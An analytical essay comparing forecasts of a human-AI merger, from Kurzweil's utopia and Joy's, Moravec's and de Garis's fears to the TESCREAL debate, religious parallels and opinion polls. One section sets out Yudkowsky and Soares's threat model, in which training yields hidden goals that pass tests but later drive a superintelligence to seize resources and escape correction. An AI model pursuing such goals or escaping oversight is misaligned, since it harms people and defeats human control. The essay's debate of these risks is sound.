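Agar and Kurzweil expect much the same technology, but Kurzweil sees uploading as a way to live longer and Agar sees it as a bet that most people should refuse. More generally, optimists and pessimists about the merger often agree on what machines will be able to do, but disagree about who will control them and whether the beings who come out of the process will still be human.

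### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, looked at how 300 works of fiction and non-fiction imagine intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they identify four hopes, each paired with a matching fear. Each hope differs from its fear mainly in whether people stay in control.

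Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, then tested all eight ideas in a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. Respondents rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

| Hope | Excited | Concerned | Matching fear | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Immortality*: much longer lives | 25% | 21% | *Inhumanity*: losing one's identity | 8% | 38% |
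| *Ease*: a life free of work | 29% | 13% | *Obsolescence*: becoming redundant | 8% | 51% |
| *Gratification*: AI fulfils every desire | 11% | 30% | *Alienation*: people no longer need each other | 8% | 51% |
| *Dominance*: power over others | 17% | 34% | *Uprising*: AI turns against people | 7% | 45% |

Cave and Dihal argued that "the conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible." Dihal's reason, given in a lecture summary, is that machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and those qualities would also let the machines choose not to. A machine that can run a household without supervision has to decide for itself what to do, so it could decide to do something its owner does not want.

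In some pairs, the hope and the fear describe the same event. Ease and obsolescence both describe machines taking over people's work. Whether someone who loses a job this way lives in leisure or poverty depends on whether they still have an income. Immortality and inhumanity can also describe the same event, judged by different theories of what it takes to survive. But dominance and uprising are different events, because the weapons obey their owners only in the first. Better engineering could prevent an uprising, but it could not settle whether a person with a silicon brain is still the same person.

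The survey gives the pairing some support. Respondents were more concerned than excited about gratification, even though the question described it as a perfect friend who is always there to listen. Cave and colleagues think people recognized a situation they disliked despite the cheerful wording. A simpler explanation, which the survey cannot rule out, is that many respondents were wary of AI in any form.

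### Kurzweil's utopia

Kurzweil describes the coming period as "neither utopian nor dystopian" in the opening chapter of his 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library published online as *The Six Epochs* (2005). But most of what he promises is good. He says people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. By the end of the century, he says, the non-biological part of their intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. *Machines of Loving Grace* sums up the result as a world without poverty, disease or want, and reports his promise that people will also become funnier, sexier and more musical.

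Kurzweil's last epoch, in which the universe "wakes up", might worry a biological person. People need a planet with air, soil and sunlight, but computers could use the same matter and energy. Whether people keep what they need depends on who decides how those resources are used.

Critics object that Kurzweil explains how much technology will produce but says too little about who will own it. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024) examines human enhancement together with advanced capitalism. Kurzweil's answer in 2005 was that technology would bring abundance. He dismissed the worry that longer lives would exhaust the world's resources, because he expected nanotechnology in the 2020s to make almost any product from cheap raw materials. No machine that can do this exists yet, with three years of the decade left.

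Abundance would help people who own no machines only if their share of the world's output shrinks by a smaller factor than output grows. Suppose machines raise output a thousandfold while these people's share falls from 60 percent to 0.1 percent. If today's output is 1, their income rises from 0.6 to 1, so they are better off despite the enormous inequality. If their share falls to 0.01 percent instead, their income drops to 0.1, a sixth of what they had.

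Kurzweil has also long argued that new technology is expensive and unreliable at first but soon becomes cheap and good, as mobile phones did. That is a reasonable answer about phones, which give the first buyers little power over everyone else, but enhanced intelligence might be different. If an enhancement doubles in power every 16 months, the doubling time Kurzweil now gives for computing, people with a five-year lead would stay about 13 times ahead even as the latecomers improve, and they could use that advantage to write the rules.

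Kurzweil does address the problem. The contents page of his 2024 book, subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, lists about forty pages on the future of jobs and about twenty in a chapter called "Peril". But his curves forecast only what technology can do, not how people will share the results, which is a political question.

### Machines that destroy or displace people

Bill Joy became alarmed after reading Kurzweil's utopian forecast. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading part of his next book, in which Kurzweil promised near immortality through becoming one with robots. Joy accepted much of the forecast. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this could be enough to make Kurzweil's dreams possible. But he doubted that the result would be good,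 because in his experience engineers overestimate their design abilities.

One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy more than the rest, and he learned only on turning the page that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer and criminally insane, but felt he had to answer the argument. It begins by supposing that machines can do everything better than people, which leaves two possibilities:

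- *People let machines decide.* Nobody hands over power deliberately. People accept the machines' decisions because they bring better results, until society becomes too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would be suicide.
- *People keep control.* A small elite then runs the large systems, and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might kill the rest of humanity, let it die out, or look after it like domestic animals.

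The first possibility plausibly describes drift, but it assumes that people never make the effort to keep a way to reverse it. Airlines train pilots to fly by hand even though autopilots do most of the flying. A society could make a similar effort to preserve skills in other fields. The second possibility assumes that an elite would do what it could do. Rich countries already support many people whose work nobody needs, including the retired, though those people can vote and their relatives can strike.

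Joy found a similar argument in Moravec's book *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, mammals from the north displaced nearly all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robot industries to displace humans in the same way in a completely free market, competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he added that governments could tax the robots and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. The comparison with marsupials therefore holds only if governments lose the power to tax companies that are more intelligent than they are.

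Joy worried most about machines that copy themselves because, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, one replicator can become many. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would have become about 69 billion. Such machines might reduce all life to dust, a danger people call "grey goo". Modis's objection to Kurzweil also applies to this exponential growth, because replicators would run short of energy and materials. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing with atomic precision doesn't require free-living replicators and that nobody would build them by accident, although someone might still build them on purpose.

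Vinge thought there were worse outcomes than extinction. He expected a posthuman world to have many uses for minds of roughly human ability, as parts of larger minds or inside ordinary devices. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite humanlike, but so devoted to a single task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He also repeated Drexler's suggestion that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

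Vinge then noticed that his best case, though in some ways a dream come true, was also "a lot like the worst-case scenario". In the kindest future he could imagine, people become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasts. To do so they must grow, join with other minds at very high speed, and copy or merge pieces of themselves to suit the problem at hand. As in the worst case, minds are divisible, and their parts are fitted to tasks.

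He concluded that the new era would be too different for ideas of good and evil to apply, because he thought these ideas assume separate minds that communicate slowly. That probably goes too far. A mind that reshapes itself for work it cares about is better off than one reshaped by somebody else, and a component that suffers would still suffer however fast its connections were.

### A war over whether to build them

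Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected people to do the killing before the machines had a chance. de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicts that building "artilects", or godlike artificial intellects, will be the great political question of the century, as the ownership of capital was in the twentieth. He divides humanity into three camps:

- *Cosmists* want to build artilects, which they regard as the next step in evolution and almost as gods.
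- *Terrans* want to prevent it, because artilects might treat people as pests.
- *Cyborgs* want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

He estimates the stakes from hardware alone. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom could process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as much. He expected such storage by about 2020, but engineers are still far from achieving it.

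The war begins because the Terrans can no longer win once artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, so they must strike before then. The Cosmists can see this coming and prepare. Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by turning everyone into artilects, but de Garis thinks the Cyborgs will bring it closer. Terrans will see little difference between an artilect and a person whose brain is mostly machine, and they will panic as they see more and more Cyborgs in daily life. Altman's idea that merging puts everyone on one team fails here because many people may not want to merge.

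De Garis estimates the number of deaths by extrapolating from past wars. He puts the toll at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and concludes that a major war late this century will kill billions. The arithmetic roughly works, since deaths rose about 75-fold between 1815 and 1945, and another 75-fold rise over the next 130 years would give 5.6 billion by 2075. But he chose three wars with rising death tolls. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people by 1864, as many as his figure for the First World War, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many as the Second.

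De Garis's plot also has a gap, since it only works if the Terrans can take over the world but cannot enforce a law. He expects them to seize control of a world government before they attack. They could then close the factories and arrest anyone who reopened them, which would be easier than exterminating the Cosmists and much less likely to start a war.

When de Garis asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split between 60–40 and 40–60. He takes this as a sign that the conflict will be bitter. But he also thinks most people, himself included, feel both awe and horror, and people who are torn may be more willing to compromise than people committed to one side. Opponents of AI in 2026 have mostly protested peacefully, though a few have turned to sabotage.

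### The end of humanity by merger

In a third kind of apocalypse, humanity ends because the merger goes exactly as its supporters hope. The philosopher Émile Torres, who doubts Altman's reassurances about replacement, distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which the human species disappears for good, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If everyone chose to upload over the next two centuries and the last biological human died peacefully in 2226, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

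Kurzweil and Torres could agree about every event in that history. Kurzweil would say that humanity had outgrown its biology, because he defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, while Torres would say that the species had ended. We can't settle who is right by defining "human". The more important questions are whether the people who uploaded survived, whether they had a real choice, and whether the existence of biological humans is valuable in itself, as many people think the existence of tigers is.

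Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the appeal of such futures to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly about using technology to remake people or spread intelligence through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. In a 2024 paper, Torres and Gebru argue that the race to build AGI rests on values inherited from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

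Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises it as the problem of building a safe system whose uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge because someone has specified the load it must carry. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for particular purposes.

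The label has provoked objections. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the seven ideologies as only loosely connected and asks whether the name is informative. It is a poor predictor of what members of the group want done about AI, which is a fair test of its usefulness. Altman's company builds AGI, while Yudkowsky, who helped to found both singularitarianism and rationalism, wants governments to ban it. Torres answers, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that AI's boosters and doomers come from the same background. That may explain why both sides take godlike machines so seriously, even though they disagree about whether to build them.

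Transhumanists reject the comparison with eugenics because governments forced eugenics on people, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose. Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) condemns coercive eugenics. This is a good reply as long as the choice is free, but a weaker one if employers start to require implants. The history matters less than either side suggests. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, and their statistical methods still work. But their example is a reason to look carefully at any plan that ranks people by intelligence.

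Kurzweil answered the broader charge in 2005. He wrote that people fear losing their humanity because every machine they have encountered lacks the subtlety of living things, and that future machines will match and then exceed "the best of human traits." The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis is probably right that people would adapt, but people can also adapt to things that are bad for them.

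### Pessimists who think people can choose

Expecting disaster is different from thinking that no one can prevent it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, predict the worst outcome of any of these writers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has three main steps:

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on the training tasks.
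2. Such training can produce many different goals that lead to the same good behaviour in training and to very different behaviour elsewhere.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would use the resources people need to live, and people would lose any fight with it.

The main dispute is whether engineers will get to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will be left to correct the first failure with a superintelligence. Their critics expect AI to improve in stages, so that engineers can find the faults in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method which works on a system too weak to escape may fail on one that can. Experience with today's models can't settle this, since none of them could defeat humanity.

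The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. If b is the probability that someone builds a superintelligence, and d is the probability that it then kills everyone, the risk from superintelligence is b × d. Yudkowsky and Soares put d close to 100 percent, but they wrote the book to reduce b. They call for an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence and monitor advanced chips. If d is 95 percent, lowering b from 80 to 10 percent would cut the risk from 76 to 9.5 percent.

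Joy was also a pessimist, but he thought the outcome was still open. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, and he ended his essay by saying that whether humanity survives its technologies "is not yet decided." De Garis disagreed. He wrote that building artilects "will be inevitable, because we will choose to do it", and argued that not building them would go against human nature. About half of the people in his own audiences vote against building them, which is evidence against his claim.

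| Writer | Expected result if the technology arrives | Can people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Longer lives and expanded minds | No |
| Hyperdimensional | People keep their importance by augmenting themselves | Yes, by failing to try |
| Vinge | Extinction or worse, or at best a transformed humanity | No, if it is feasible |
| de Garis | A war that kills billions | No |
| Joy | Humanity lost, perhaps extinct | Yes |
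| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Yes |

Optimists and pessimists therefore each disagree among themselves about whether the merger is inevitable. The two groups' estimates of the danger can also be closer than their reputations suggest. Joy quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who saw "a better than even chance of making it through." Taken literally, Kurzweil's estimate allows an almost 50 percent chance of failure, so someone who accepts it can hope for a merger but can't consistently call it inevitable.

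### The comparison with religious prophecy

Several scholars think the story owes its shape to religion. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books about robots and AI: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, evolution takes the place of God, and the flawed world is one of bodies that learn slowly, forget and die. The new world is virtual, and uploaded minds live there as software. The dead may return too, because both men expect future computers to reconstruct them in convincing detail.

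Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that ancient apocalypses were preordained, and that Moravec and Kurzweil similarly treat progress as inevitable. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes a sentence from Kurzweil's latest book that shows the resemblance: "Humanity's millennia-long march toward the Singularity has become a sprint." Calling progress a march implies that it has a destination, which a graph of chip prices does not show.

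The historian David Noble traced the connection much further back in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that since the Middle Ages many Europeans had seen the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in Eden, and he followed this hope through to space travel, genetic engineering and AI. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn drew the comparison from her own life. She studied at a Bible college, lost her faith, then became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she recounts realising later that Kurzweil's book had restored much of what she had stopped believing, including a history that moves through stages towards resurrection.

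In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), the logician Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, compared the grounds for believing in the singularity and in the miracles of Christianity, rather than the contents of the beliefs. Both beliefs concern important events, distant in time, that nobody present has seen. Such a belief can still be rational if a sound argument or good evidence supports it. They judged that belief in the singularity had neither and so relied on faith, but they did not conclude that the singularity wouldn't happen.

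That verdict on the evidence needs updating for the part of the story about superhuman AI. Before 2012, computer programs had occasionally solved open problems in mathematics, such as the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but in 2026 a single model solved or made progress on hundreds. Someone in 2026 who expects superhuman AI is extrapolating from results, perhaps wrongly, rather than relying on faith alone. The verdict still applies quite well to the belief that people will then merge with AI.

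Resembling a religious story doesn't make a forecast false. Georges Lemaître, the physicist who first proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some colleagues distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but later observations supported it. The religious comparison can still help readers judge how much other people's belief in a forecast should count as evidence for it.

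Suppose a reader gives the merger a 10 percent chance and then learns that many clever people believe in it. If a true forecast would attract such a following 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time, the reader's estimate should rise to 50 percent. But if the promise of eternal life would attract that following to a false forecast 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. The promise weakens the evidence from the number of believers, but not the evidence from measurements of computing power or from a proof that anyone can check.

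The comparison may also help explain why the story has outlived its missed dates. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, most gave up, but some decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven, where no one could see it. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. A singularity that arrives too gradually for anyone to notice is hard to disprove for the same reason. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and two other psychologists claimed that believers in a flying-saucer prophecy became more eager to win converts after it failed. But Thomas Kelly, who examined the archives, argued in 2025 that the group had soon fallen apart, so this case is poor support for a general rule.

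Missed dates may also just mean that the work is late, as engineers often are with things they eventually build. One way to tell forecasting from prophecy is to check whether the forecaster has said in advance what would prove them wrong. Kurzweil does better on this test than most prophets. He has bet money on his prediction for 2029, and his forecast that people will begin connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s will be easy to check by 2040.

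Geraci thinks the beliefs matter whether or not they are plausible, because they influence what people fund and build. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in favour of nanotechnology research, and a 2007 congressional report discussed the Singularity. He also helped to found Singularity University, which used his books as textbooks and received about 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. None of this shows that the books changed what engineers built, and Geraci accepts that Western robotics doesn't depend on their promises.

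He contrasts this with Japan, where in Shinto tradition objects as well as people can have a sacred spirit. When factories there first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he has said he does not know whether a robot could ever be conscious. A culture can therefore give robots a religious meaning without expecting them to help people escape their bodies. Japan's attitude to robots has other possible causes, such as a shortage of workers, but the contrast still suggests that merging with machines is only one of the stories people can tell about them.

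The comparison also fits the pessimists, and *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends it to today's talk of AI doom. Apocalyptic writings contain both the destruction of the old world and the creation of a new one, so the same tradition can supply Kurzweil's paradise and de Garis's final battle. The comparison fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they promise no paradise and the disaster they predict is avoidable. Their book is closer to the story of Jonah, who warns the people of Nineveh that God will destroy the city in forty days. The people change their ways, and God spares them. In the 1950s, the philosopher Martin Buber distinguished prophets, who speak to people with a choice to make, from apocalyptic writers, for whom the future is already fixed.

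### What the public thinks of merging

Merging humanity with machines would need the consent of billions of people, and most of those polled do not like the idea. Frascaria, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies*, use repeated surveys in Switzerland to track what people think of implants under the skin and brain-computer interfaces, and whether they use them. In Japan, a project to combine brains with AI surveyed researchers and the public. Medical Xpress (2023), in *Survey of researchers and the public on attitudes toward BRAIN–AI convergence*, lists problems it expects experts to examine, including the privacy of information in the brain, inequality and identity.

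Pew Research Center reported in March 2022 that 56 percent of U.S. adults thought widespread use of brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be bad for society. Thirteen percent thought it would be good, and 31 percent were unsure. Seventy-eight percent did not want such a chip in their own brains, while 20 percent did. A majority also expected people to feel pressure to get one.

The fifth of American adults who told Pew they would want a brain chip amount to more than 50 million people, enough to support a large industry if they meant it. Some probably didn't, because the question described a chip that improves thinking but not the operation needed to implant it. But opposition can also fade, as it did with in vitro fertilisation. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought IVF was against God's will. By 1978, when the first baby conceived this way was born, more than half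 said they would consider using it. IVF gave couples something they badly wanted and could not get otherwise, and no brain chip yet does that for healthy people.

Cave and colleagues came closest to asking about the merger itself in their British survey, published in 2019. Respondents read that AI "might enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human." Of the eight ideas in the survey, the fewest people had heard of this one (13 percent) and the fewest thought it likely (12 percent). Even so, 38 percent were concerned about it and only 8 percent were excited. People were much more positive about AI that might let them live forever through better medicine, although in Kurzweil's account the two go together.

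About 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said they were too old or that nobody would ask them, and others gave determinist reasons. One wrote, "Companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks." A few said consumers could have some influence together by choosing which products to buy. Consumers would have more influence over implants, because companies can't sell them to people who refuse them.

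Earlier American opinion was similarly divided. Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* (2016) asked about a surgically implanted chip that would greatly improve a healthy person's mental abilities. McKnight's Senior Living reports that, in a survey of more than 4,000 people, 69 percent were worried about such a chip and 34 percent were enthusiastic. These figures total 103 percent, so at least 3 percent felt both. In the same survey, 73 percent expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy could get them at first, and 74 percent thought the chips would be available before anyone fully understood their effects.

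A question's wording can shift poll results much further. CBN News' *Would You Microchip Your Brain* reports a Zogby poll that asked whether brain chips were the next level of human evolution or would bring humanity "under totalitarian control". 77 percent feared totalitarian control and 10 percent expected better lives. The question offered only a utopia or an apocalypse, so the results are weak evidence of how many people would accept an implant that was merely useful.
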